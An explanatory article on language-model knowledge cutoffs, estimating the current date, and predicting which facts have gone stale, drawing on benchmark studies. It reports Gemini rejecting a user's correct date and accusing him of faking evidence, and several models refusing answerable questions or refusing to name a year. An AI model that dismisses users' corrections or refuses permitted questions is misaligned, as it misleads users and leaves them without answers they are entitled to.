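# How a language model should treat claims that may have been overturned since its training

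## What a model's knowledge cutoff means for the claims it makes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build it from a very large collection of writing, mostly web pages, but also books, news reports, scientific papers and computer code. The collection stops at some date, and people use the model for months or years after that. In that time, officeholders leave, trials report results, courts issue rulings and journals withdraw papers. Unless the conversation includes news of these changes, the model answers from the older text, often with no sign that anything might have changed.

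A *stale claim* is a claim that was correct, or the accepted view, when the training text ended and no longer is. Most of what a model has learned has not gone stale. The boiling point of water, for example, will be the same next year, and hedging on it would be tiresome and slightly misleading. So a model has to notice what has changed and leave the rest alone. Both depend on knowing where its knowledge ends, and that boundary is less sharp than the single month developers tend to publish.

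### How facts get in and why they stay

Training begins with pretraining, in which software has the model predict each next word or word fragment in the text. The software adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the correct word or fragment slightly more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product, because encoding the fact that Paris is the capital of France helps it predict sentences about France. In a later stage, post-training, developers adjust the parameters again using sample instructions and human preferences, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

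Training does not store each fact with a date. If a thousand articles from 2022 describe someone as a company's chief executive, the model becomes likely to generate text that describes the person that way in the present tense, and this remains likely after the person has left.

Developers seldom keep training a model on new text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: continued training is impractical for large models, and it risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new data damages knowledge or abilities the model already had. Customers also want a model's behaviour to stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page offers fixed snapshots to keep behaviour consistent, and according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, every model name in its Claude family points to a pinned version.

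News can still reach a fixed model through its input. One route is retrieval, which means fetching outside documents, for instance by web search, for the model to use in its answer. The developer can also write the news into the standing instructions that precede every conversation, though this covers only the few events somebody has thought to list. Willison (2026) reproduced one such passage, in which Anthropic tells Claude that the company suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

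### Two dates for one model

The *training cutoff* is the date of the latest material in a model's training data. The *reliable knowledge cutoff* is the date up to which the developer considers the model's knowledge dependable. Anthropic has published both for many of its models. The two dates are sometimes the same, as on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which lists June 2026 for both. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic puts the training cutoff at January 2026 and the reliable cutoff at August 2025, and for Sonnet 4.5 the dates are July 2025 and January 2025. Those two models were trained on text from the months between their cutoffs, but Anthropic does not vouch for their knowledge of that period.

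Other developers publish only one date. OpenAI lists 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's "knowledge cutoff" without specifying which kind it means. Anthropic distinguishes a model's reliable cutoff from its training cutoff, but its help page for ordinary users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, mixes the two. The page gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, but that is its reliable cutoff, while the July 2025 date it gives for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a training cutoff. When both dates are available, the earlier one is the safer starting point for judging whether a claim may be out of date.

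The *gap* is the time between a model's cutoff and the moment somebody asks it a question. Some of it exists on the day of release, because post-training and testing take time. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with knowledge that Anthropic (2026) describes as most reliable up to May, a gap of about two months. Haiku 4.5 came out on 15 October 2025 with a reliable cutoff of February 2025, a gap of about eight months. The gap then grows for as long as the model is in use. Haiku 4.5 was still in Anthropic's current line-up in September 2026, nineteen months past its reliable cutoff. Amazon Web Services' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a launch date of 8 September 2026 and an end of life no sooner than 8 September 2027, so that model's gap will grow from about four months to at least sixteen.

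### Why the edge is blurred

In *Dated Data* (2024), an early study, Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues tested whether a model has full knowledge up to its stated cutoff and none after it, as the stated date suggests. Their method, which Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains, was to feed a model successive dated versions of the same documents and measure its perplexity on each. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. A model trained mostly on an article's 2020 wording should have lower perplexity on that wording than on later rewrites. The point where perplexity starts to rise is therefore an estimate of the model's effective cutoff for that subject.

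In many cases the effective cutoff was significantly older than the claimed one. Ai2, the institute that makes the open model Olmo, describes two causes. A recent web crawl still picks up pages that haven't been updated for years. Deduplication, which removes repeated and near-identical text, can also obscure which version of a document ends up in the training data. The researchers could check which versions Olmo's training data included because it is public, but they could not confirm their results for closed models in the same way.

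A model's knowledge of one subject can be from this year while its knowledge of another is several years old. This unevenness matters more for stale claims than a uniform lag would, because no single date corrects for it.

Perplexity tests also need access to a model's internal probabilities, which commercial developers often withhold, whereas LLMLagBench needs only the model's answers. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and manually selected the 1,713 whose answers nobody could have worked out beforehand. The date on which Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive qualified, unlike predictable dates such as Cinco de Mayo. The final set had about seven questions for each week. The researchers instructed each model to write "I don't know" when it did not know the answer, and a second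 language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, the grader agreed well with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers then ordered the scores by event date and ran a changepoint search. The algorithm divides the series into segments, each with its own average, and finds the cuts that best fit the scores, with a penalty for each extra cut to avoid fitting noise. A cut where the average falls sharply is a probable edge of the training data.

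| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Drops detected by Pęzik and colleagues | Cutoff the model gave when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

Grok-4 comes closest to having a clean cutoff. It averaged about 1.7 out of 2 on events up to late 2024, after which its scores collapsed and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. The results for gpt-oss-120b are less clear. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that its reliable knowledge ends some ten months before its stated cutoff. But it averaged only 0.72 even on earlier events, and on the project's public leaderboard it scored 0.24 for events of 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. Its training data probably included some text from 2024, but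 the model learned little from it.

For Sonnet 4, the drop at the end of 2024, close to the date Anthropic gives, is much better evidence of a boundary than the drop in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop marks the end of a first round of pretraining, with thinner updates afterwards. But at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, show their first drop in one of the same two weeks of that month, and nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting text at the same time. A shared source of web text that thins out at that point would explain the coincidence, and so would a run of harder questions.

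Monthly scores show that a model's knowledge can fade before its stated cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives a reliable cutoff of May 2025 and a training cutoff of August 2025. On the leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues, the model averages 1.5 on events from December 2024, 1.09 on those from January 2025, 0.62 on February and 0.14 on May. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drops faster, from 1.57 in November 2024 to 0.14 in January 2025, its stated cutoff. A likely reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so at any cutoff the training data has the least text about the latest months. The questions cover single news events, some of them obscure, and a model may do better on the main developments in a field. Even so, a claim about the last few months before a stated cutoff deserves nearly as much caution as a claim about the months after it.

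Pęzik and colleagues warn that their grader could give an outdated answer a high mark because it is plausible. For example, a model asked for the date of George Foreman's death (21 March 2025) may reply that he is still alive. They judge such errors too rare to affect the cutoff dates they detect.

### Four ways a claim goes out of date

Sometimes the world changes. A model whose text ended in October 2022 will name Bob Chapek as the head of Disney, and Iger's return came that November. Sometimes a pending matter is settled: in February 2025 the mathematicians Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl posted a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which every earlier text calls open. A finding can also be withdrawn or reversed, as when *Nature* in June 2024 retracted a much-cited 2006 paper on a protein thought to impair memory in Alzheimer's disease. And an authority can replace a rule. The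 European Union set a new limit for lead in workers' blood in February 2024. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a Meta model with an earlier cutoff, whether a level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers required intervention, it applied higher American thresholds and gave no hint that its information might be old. (Part of that error is about jurisdiction, since a European limit does not replace an American one.)

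Two of these old claims remain true with a date attached, since Chapek did run Disney in October 2022 and the conjecture was open in 2024. Adding a date does not make a withdrawn finding true, and the most anyone can say is that people accepted it at the time. An *overturned claim* is any claim that a later result, ruling, retraction or event has shown to be wrong or has replaced.

A stale claim differs from a fabricated one, such as an invented score for a match played after the training data ended, which has no source. A stale claim had good sources, perhaps thousands of them, so the model is likely to state it fluently and consistently each time somebody asks. It also differs from a claim that was already wrong at the cutoff because the model garbled a fact or learned a common misconception. The low score of gpt-oss-120b on events well inside its training period reflects failures unrelated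 to the passage of time. Telling a user that such an answer "may have changed since training" would give the wrong reason for doubting it.

### Two opposite errors

A model can state an outdated claim as current or express doubt about a claim that has not changed. A *staleness flag* is any wording that indicates a claim may have changed since training, and a *false flag* is a staleness flag attached to a claim that has not.

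The refusal rates that Pęzik and colleagues recorded show both tendencies. On events after its last detected drop, Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined only about 13% of questions and got nearly all the rest wrong. Sonnet 4 rightly declined 95% of questions about events past its cutoff, but it also declined 47% of those about events between February 2023 and December 2024, a period its training data covers. Many of those refusals were no doubt because it didn't know about minor news. The wrong cutoffs that models give for themselves are harder to excuse. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, and if it acted on that date, it would treat nearly three years of its training text as unknown.

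Stating an outdated claim as current and flagging a claim that still holds are both errors, but they do different amounts of harm, depending on the question. An outdated dosage can injure someone, whereas a needless caveat on a dosage wastes a few seconds, though such caveats add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100 claims people ask a model about have changed. A model that never flags anything misleads its users five times, while one that flags everything issues 95 false flags along with the five useful ones. Because the flags all read alike, users can't tell which five claims to check and will probably stop reading the flags. Making the model more or less cautious overall reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the model needs a way to tell which claims are likely to have changed, starting with how long ago its cutoff was and how quickly claims of each kind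 tend to change.

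## Working out how much time has passed since training

A model needs today's date to work out how much time has passed since training, but it has no internal clock. Unless the input contains a date, the model has only its training text to go on, all of which was written before the cutoff. In that text, writers describe the last well-covered year in the present tense and mention later years only in plans and forecasts. A model that continues such text in the most probable way will treat its cutoff as the present.

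### The year in the grammar and the year in the answer

In the most direct measurement of this, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University tested models on two tasks (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, 2026).

The *associative task* infers the model's current year from the verb tenses it predicts, without mentioning the present. The researchers give the model the words "In 1960 there", changing the year to cover 1950 to 2050, and record the probabilities it assigns to the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. The model's associative current year is the first year in which the present and future forms are together more probable than the past forms. The *declarative task* asks the model for the year in ten different wordings and averages the answers.

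On the associative task, 13 base models (pretrained only) missed their training cutoffs by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* missed by 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, and more than half of the remaining error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, which gave January 2029.

The tense seems to come directly from the training text. For Ai2's OLMo2 models, whose data is public, the researchers counted how often each year appears with past-tense verbs and how often with present- or future-tense verbs. For the first stage of pretraining, the counts alone imply a current year of 2017 or 2020, depending on how strictly one counts. For the second stage, they imply 2023 or 2024. The two models they tested also shifted to later years, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to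 2023 and 2024 after the second.

A model learns later, in post-training, what year to give when asked. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo2 model gave answers averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten wordings. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which the model learns from sample instructions and answers, it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data, the model answered 2223. So the year a chat model gives depends a good deal on the years in its sample conversations.

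The two tasks also rely on different parts of the network. For the associative task, the researchers ran OLMo2-7B on pairs of prompts with different years and copied the value along a single direction in the network's internal state, at the position of the year, from one run to the other. This was enough to switch the tense, and it worked across most of the network's layers. It resembles the way models recall facts, with a tense linked to 1960 much as a capital is linked to France. For the declarative task, the researchers switched off parts of the network a few layers at a time. The parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question, and they found no common location.

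This separation makes the current year hard to update. The researchers tried several ways to update the year in OLMo2-1B, but none changed both measures together.

| Intervention by van Adrichem and colleagues | Effect on the declarative year | Effect on the associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Target year in the system prompt | Correct for 50.7% of 351 target years | Correct for 1.4% |
| The same, after fine-tuning with a dated system prompt | Correct for 94.6% | Correct for 1.7% |
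| Fine-tuning on data with every year shifted | Within one year of all eight targets | Exact for one target of eight |
| Editing the weights to change the stated year | Exact for all eight targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the weights to change the tense | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

(The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that precedes a conversation.) Larger and newer models had the same problem. Qwen3.5-27B gave the supplied year every time, but its verb tenses matched that year for only 53.3% of target years, and none of the other Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models tested reached 40%. Some models also often failed to repeat the year itself. Gemma3-27B gave the supplied year only 29.6% of the time. That figure probably understates how often it would accept a realistic date, since the targets ran from 1900 to 2250 and most were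 implausible as the current year.

The associative task covers one narrow kind of sentence, and a model that writes "in 2025 there will be" may still reason correctly about 2025. But the result gives some reason to doubt that a line with today's date is enough, since a model can repeat the date and still treat last year as the future. The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published results from the test for the leading closed models.

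### Gemini and the year 2025

A model that takes its training cutoff for the present may hold to the wrong date even when a user corrects it. In April 2025 a user of Gemini 2.5 posted an exchange on Google's developer forum under the title *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). The model had blamed the 2025 timestamps in a script's output on a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user replied that it was 3 April 2025, the model listed possible explanations in its reasoning and ranked a typo as the most likely. It then answered that its "internal system clock", which it did not have, showed 3 April 2024. Another user in the thread reported that the model kept blaming a wrong date for a fault in a Windows network, which led the user to look for a problem that did not exist.

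Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had a longer argument about the date with Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and search results as proof. Gemini replied that he was trying to trick it and that the images were AI-generated, and it pointed to what it called "dead giveaways" in them. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once Gemini could run its own searches, it accepted the date, wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised.

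Gemini's reasoning was defensible given its starting point. Suppose a model thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 2025, and that a set of 2025 headlines is 20 times as likely to turn up if they are real as if someone has made them up. The headlines raise the 1% to only about 17%, so forgery remains the more likely explanation. A model that starts at 95% and weighs the headlines the same way ends above 99%. A model in use is almost certainly past its cutoff, so it should expect to meet events it has never heard of.

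Access to search does not always correct a model's assumptions about the date. In February 2026, a user with search switched on asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning treated the search results, which had 2026 dates and named JD Vance as vice-president, as satire or an alternate reality. On other questions it treated real competing models as fictional. It also took the date in its own prompt as a sign that it was being tested. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, but it wasted a lot of reasoning reaching them.

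This looks like what van Adrichem and colleagues measured, where supplying a date changes the year a model states and little else, though nobody outside Google can check whether the cause is the same. Some users suspect a side effect of training against prompt injection, which is text planted in a document to take control of a model. A model trained to reject strange text may also reject strange news. These are all reports from individual users, so they don't show how often the fault occurs, and it is unclear whether the newest models still have it. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns of a related weakness, that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts what it learned, although the guide's example is a made-up claim about crabs and not a date.

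### A supplied date, then dates in the conversation, then an estimate

If the input gives today's date, the model should use it. Developers can easily add the date, and Meta's Llama 3 models take it in their system prompt. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (tanaikech, 2025) reports that Gemini declined to name a date at first, but used the date once it was in the system instruction. The model should expect a date well past its training cutoff, so such a date is not evidence of a test or a broken clock. If the date is earlier than events the model knows about, the model has good reason to suspect a mistake.

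The date in a prompt has to update automatically. Tabbit's *Google官方 结构化提示与Agent系统指令*, a collection of prompts in Chinese, reproduces Google's suggested instruction for Gemini 3.5 Flash to follow the provided time when writing search queries, along with the line "Remember it is 2026 this year." This makes sense because a model that treats 2024 as the current year will search for the best laptops of 2024. But if a developer pastes that line into a prompt and never updates it, the model will have the wrong year from 1 January 2027.

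If the model isn't given the current date, the next best evidence is anything dated in the conversation. Log files, email headers, invoices and article bylines record things that have already happened, so today can't be earlier than the latest date among them. An error log dated 3 March 2026, for example, means that today is 3 March 2026 or later. Software versions and product names the model doesn't recognise are weaker evidence that time has passed. Dates of planned events don't help, because the events may not have happened yet. A single odd timestamp may be a typo, but that is very unlikely when several agree.

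A dated log in the conversation establishes only the earliest possible current date, because the log may be a year old when somebody pastes it in. The model still has to estimate how much later the current date is likely to be. If the conversation contains no dates, the model has to estimate the whole gap since training.

### Estimating the gap

A simple assumption is that people use a model evenly from 6 to 24 months after its training cutoff. The expected time since the cutoff is then the midpoint, (6 + 24) / 2 = 15 months, and the chance that more than a year has passed is (24 − 12) / (24 − 6) = 12/18, or two thirds. If a log in the conversation shows that at least 14 months have passed, the range shrinks to between 14 and 24 months, and the expected time rises to 19 months.

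These figures can be checked against developers' published dates, and the table does this for eleven models. The Claude dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists retirements, and *The next generation of Claude Models*, which gives older models' cutoffs. For the GPT models, the shutdown dates come from OpenAI's list and the cutoffs from OpenAI's *GPT-5* page and Koog's software documentation page *GPT5_1*. The release date is the one in each model's name, which is usually within a few weeks of the actual release. The gap is measured from the reliable cutoff where Anthropic gives one. The retirement dates for Opus 4.5 and the two GPT models are still only scheduled.

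| Model | Cutoff | Gap at release (months) | Gap at retirement (months) | Share of service with a gap over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | August 2023 | 7 | 32 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 6 | 29 | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | July 2024 | 3 | 19 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | 4 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | January 2025 | 4 | 17 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | January 2025 | 7 | 19 | 58% |
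| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 8 | 22 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | 6 | 20 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 10 | 26 | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 13 | 30 | 100% |

On average, these models entered service 6.5 months after their training cutoffs and left it, or will leave it, 22.5 months after them. The midpoint is 14.5 months, and the gap exceeds a year for 62% of the time in service. These figures are close to the assumption, but individual models vary widely. Sonnet 3.7 was less than a year past its cutoff for two thirds of its time in service, and GPT-5.1 was already more than a year past its cutoff at release.

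The assumption that use is spread evenly over time is less reliable than the dates. Many people move to a new model when one appears, which concentrates use in the early months and shortens the typical gap. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it for as long as they like, which can lengthen the gap.

Recent Claude models are also released closer to their training cutoffs. Anthropic gives Opus 5.5's cutoff as June 2026, and the model will not retire before September 2027. If it were in service from about 3 months after its cutoff until 15 months after, the expected gap would be 9 months, and the chance of a gap of more than a year would be only a quarter. But earliest retirement dates are a poor guide to actual ones. Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date in October 2026 and was still active in December. Google has taken longer to release its models. Conffab's *Building SDKs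 in the Agentic Era* summarises a talk in which a developer of the Gemini software kit put the time between freezing the data and releasing the model at six to twelve months.

A model with no information about its own release can reasonably assume that 6 to 24 months have passed since its training, though this is probably somewhat too long for the newest Claude models. A developer who knows the release date can narrow the lower end of this range. The exact range matters little for most purposes, because any plausible range excludes zero, the answer models tend to give by default.

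### Why a model may place its own cutoff too early

To estimate how much time has passed since training, a model has to start from its training cutoff, which it often places too early. When the training data is collected, people have had the least time to write about the last months before the cutoff. Little seems to have happened in those months, so the data seems to end earlier than it does.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also found a bias toward earlier dates. Of their 13 base models, eight had an associative year earlier than their cutoff year, four matched it and one was later. With months included, the three Llama models, whose training data runs to December 2023, had an associative date of April 2023. The researchers also asked OLMo2 models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the last Summer Olympics or the latest British prime minister. The base models gave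 an answer that was current at the cutoff 4% of the time and a real but older one 81% of the time. The current answers were available during the training period, but text about the older ones had had longer to accumulate.

Thin coverage could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 placed its cutoff nine months early when Pęzik and colleagues asked, but it hardly explains why gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021. That was the well-known cutoff of early versions of ChatGPT, and gpt-oss-120b more likely picked it up from the many web pages that quote them. Web pages written before a model exists can't give that model's cutoff, so the model has to infer it unless the developer adds the date in post-training or in the prompt.

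The two errors add up. If the gap between cutoff and present is the expected 15 months, a model that places its cutoff nine months too early and then takes that date for the present is two years behind. The simplest remedy is for the developer to state the cutoff in the system prompt next to today's date. Otherwise, the model should move its estimate of the cutoff later. The cases above suggest moving it by roughly six months to a year, and the estimate should be no earlier than the latest event the model knows of with any confidence.

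This correction serves only to estimate today's date, and the reliable cutoff remains the better guide to what the model knows dependably.

### Naming a year when there is no date

A model can also go wrong by refusing to name a year. Before tanaikech supplied a date, Gemini replied that it had no clock and could only give its knowledge cutoff or say that it didn't know. Fine-tuning seems to encourage such refusals. When van Adrichem and colleagues put their "most recent" questions to fine-tuned OLMo2 models, the models refused to answer 54% of them. This caution had some benefit, since the fine-tuned models invented fewer answers than the base models, 5% against 15%.

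Refusing to answer a question about the year, though, wastes information the model has. Someone who wants to know roughly how old a person born in 1990 is, or how long a ten-year passport issued in 2019 has left, needs a year to calculate with. "I can't know the date" is true, but the user still has to work out the answer alone.

For a model with a cutoff of January 2025, such as Gemini 3 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the period from 6 to 24 months after the cutoff runs from the end of July 2025 to the end of January 2027. Five of those 18 months fall in 2025, twelve in 2026 and one in 2027. If each month is equally likely, 2026 is the best guess, with a probability of two thirds. Sonnet 4.5 spent about eleven of its fourteen months of service in 2026. Under the same assumption, the best guess is always the next calendar year for a cutoff in the first half of a year, and the year after that for a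 cutoff in the last three months.

When Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a guess that the year was 2026 would have been wrong by six weeks. That error would have done little harm, because a model that estimates that the date is between mid-2025 and early 2027 has no reason to call a headline from November 2025 fake.

If a user asks such a model what year it is and the conversation contains no date, a good answer would be, "Probably 2026. I can't see today's date, but my training data ends around January 2025, and models are usually in use for six months to two years after that." If the user then says it is 2025, the model should accept the correction and use that year from then on. If the user asks for a single best guess, the model should answer "2026" without explaining again why it can't be certain.

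## Estimating which claims are likely to have changed

Once a model has estimated how much time has passed since its training ended, it also needs an estimate of how long claims of a given kind usually stay true. In 18 months, a country could easily have changed its finance minister, but the accepted date of a battle is unlikely to have changed.

### A constant chance of change

The simplest model assumes a constant *change rate*: in every month a claim has the same chance of ceasing to be true, however long it has already lasted. If claims of one kind last D years on average, the rate is 1/D per year. To find the chance of a change over a gap of t years, divide the gap into many short steps of length s. The claim survives each step with a probability of about 1 − s/D. Multiplying these probabilities together gives a survival chance of exp(−t/D) as the steps get shorter. The chance that the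 claim has changed is therefore:

1 − exp(−t/D)

Suppose people hold an office for four years on average and the gap is 18 months. Then t/D is 1.5/4 = 0.375, and the chance that someone else now holds the office is 1 − exp(−0.375), or about 31%. For a claim with a mean duration of 1,000 years, t/D is 0.0015 and the chance that it has changed is about 0.15%.

These chances determine how many false flags a model would issue for each useful one. The ratio would be about two to one if it flagged every such officeholder, and more than 600 to one if it flagged every thousand-year claim.

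Even if the time since its training is unknown, a model can still estimate which of these claims is more likely to have changed. Between 6 and 24 months after training, the chance that the officeholder has changed rises from 12% to 39%, while the chance for the thousand-year claim stays at or below 0.2%.

Small risks add up in a long answer. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 3% chance of having changed, the chance that at least one is stale is 26% (1 − 0.97^10). Claims in one answer are often not independent, since a change of government can replace ten ministers in a day. The chance of at least one error is then lower than 26%, but an answer with one error is likely to have several.

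The most direct way to estimate D is from past changes. A country that has had 12 prime ministers in 48 years has a mean duration of four years. *HALO* (2025), a method for removing outdated entries from databases of dated facts, does something similar. It estimates a half-life from the intervals between past updates and drops a fact when its validity score falls below a threshold. (With a constant rate, the half-life is 0.69 times D, so about 2.8 years for the office above.)

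Published estimates of how fast facts change vary widely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) says, citing a 2021 paper, that more than half of time-dependent facts can go stale within months. If half went stale in six months, D would be under nine months.

Measurements on common test sets suggest much longer durations. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the time-sensitive questions from five sets and used web searches to check whether the official answers were still right in July 2025. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to their results.

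| Test set | Release | Outdated by July 2025 | Implied mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 17 years |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 6 years |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 22 years |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 7 years |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 6 years |

These durations are rough because the search system was right in only about 90% of the cases people checked, and some answers were older than the test set they came from. But the figures are all in years, and they cover only questions whose answers can change.

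### Where a constant rate fails

Many changes follow a calendar. The American presidency changes hands on 20 January after an election, and between those dates only death, resignation or removal can change it. The 31% from the formula is therefore far too high for a gap from February 2025 to August 2026. It is far too low for a gap from February 2028 to August 2029, because the term limit bars the incumbent from another term. Similarly, a statistic that an agency publishes every April goes out of date the next April. For such claims, the model should compare today's date with the next scheduled change and ignore the average. It should do the same for pending court cases and trials, since text from before the cutoff already shows that a result is coming.

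Other claims become less likely to change as they age. Statisticians often describe this with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a claim has changed by age t is 1 − exp(−(t/τ)^κ), where τ sets the time scale and κ the shape. The rate at which claims change is constant when κ is 1, rises with age when κ is above 1, and falls with age when κ is below 1. For example, with τ at four years and κ at 0.5, a new claim has a 39% chance of changing in its first year, but one that has lasted ten years has a 7% chance of changing in its eleventh. With κ at 1, the chance is 22% in both years.

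*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) fitted this distribution to the edit histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and to 1,163 simulated patient records. The shape parameter was below 1 for every group of Wikipedia facts with any observed changes and for nine of the ten medical groups. It was 1.48 for the tenth, chemotherapy drugs, because doctors give them in courses that end on schedule.

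Neither source measures truth directly. An article's opening sentence lasted a median of 43 days in this data, but editors often reword that sentence without changing the facts. The patient records come from a simulator and reflect its rules.

Part of the pattern may also come from mixing different kinds of claim. Suppose half of a set of claims last one year on average and half last 100 years. The chance that a claim picked at random changes within a year is 32%. After three years, most of the short-lived claims have changed, so the chance for a surviving claim is only 4%, although no individual claim has become less likely to change. Even if a model can't tell which kind a claim is, one that had stood for decades at the training cutoff is more likely to still hold than one that first appeared a few months before it.

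Rates can also change over time. *Attention decay in science* (2015) measured how long papers in medicine, biology, chemistry and physics went on attracting citations, and found that the period had shortened steadily in all four fields. Citations measure attention and not truth, but a field that moves on faster probably also replaces its findings faster, and a duration based on its past will then be too long. (Medical conclusions need durations of their own, since some last decades and others a few years.)

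How often an answer changes can depend on current events. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) give the example of who leads the Olympic medal table, which can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. They call such questions non-stationary and classify 1,121 of the 4,031 questions in their dataset this way.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

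Most claims have no convenient record of past changes, so a model has to estimate how long each will stay true from what it is about. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, introduced this task as *fact-duration prediction*. They turned each fact into a sentence, added the word "lasting" and two blanks, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to fill in the blanks with the fact's duration. One version predicted a single number, and another assigned probabilities to 13 durations ranging from seconds to centuries.

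The most useful training examples came from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended. The researchers measured each fact's duration from the start of one answer to the start of the next. They also tried news sentences that mention a duration, such as one about a goalkeeper's new 12-month contract, but training on these alone gave much worse predictions.

On real search questions, predictions of how long a fact would stay true were within three years of the actual duration for 65% of facts, compared with 11% when the researchers always guessed the average. The mean error was still above eight years because a few predictions were far off.

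Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to lower a question-answering system's confidence in old answers. They multiplied its original confidence by the predicted probability that the fact would last at least as long as the gap. If a system is 80% confident and the fact has a 60% chance of lasting three years, its adjusted confidence after a three-year gap is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The cruder version, which predicted a single duration, left the confidence unchanged until the gap reached that duration and then cut it to zero.

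The test used 322 questions with known answers for 2018 and 2021. The answers to 157 of them had changed between those years. T5 answered from memory, while DPR looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Against the 2021 answers, T5's accuracy fell from 36% to 17% and DPR's from 38% to 17%. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average difference between a system's confidence and its accuracy.

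| Adjustment to confidence | Calibration error, T5 | Calibration error, DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same total reduction, spread evenly over all answers | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction by predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence in every answer that had really changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Predicting how long facts stay true roughly halved the error, but much of that improvement came from lowering confidence evenly across all claims. This even reduction accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain for T5 and almost nine tenths for DPR. The rest comes from knowing which facts are short-lived, and only that part helps a model avoid wrongly flagging claims as outdated.

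In a practical test, adjusting for duration helped DPR much more than T5. The researchers set a confidence threshold above which each system's answers had been 55% accurate in 2018. In 2021, answers above that threshold were only 22% accurate for DPR and 27% accurate for T5. The adjustment raised DPR's accuracy to 44% and T5's to 29%.

Zhang and Choi also asked GPT-4 the questions, with a system prompt that gave its cutoff as September 2021 and the current date as May 2023. GPT-4 treated questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 much like those whose answers had not, declining to answer 95% of the first group and 79% of the second. Some answers in the second group may have changed after 2021, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

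Zhang and Choi list several limits. They tested one three-year gap on a small set of questions, all in English. A fact that normally lasts a decade can change after a year, and the system will still assign high confidence to the old answer. The system also doesn't account for when an answer became true. For example, it correctly classed Icelandic eruptions as infrequent but assigned high confidence to an answer from 2010, even though there had been an eruption in March 2021. Nor can it account for changing rates, such as the world's tallest building being surpassed more often as technology advances.

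### Asking whether an answer will last

A simpler task is to sort questions into those with lasting answers and those with changing ones. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, built EverGreenQA for this, a dataset of 4,757 questions in seven languages. Most came from users of an AI chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 generated another 1,449 to add more with lasting answers. Trained linguists labelled each question "evergreen" or "mutable", usually treating a fact as evergreen if it had not changed for 20 to 30 years.

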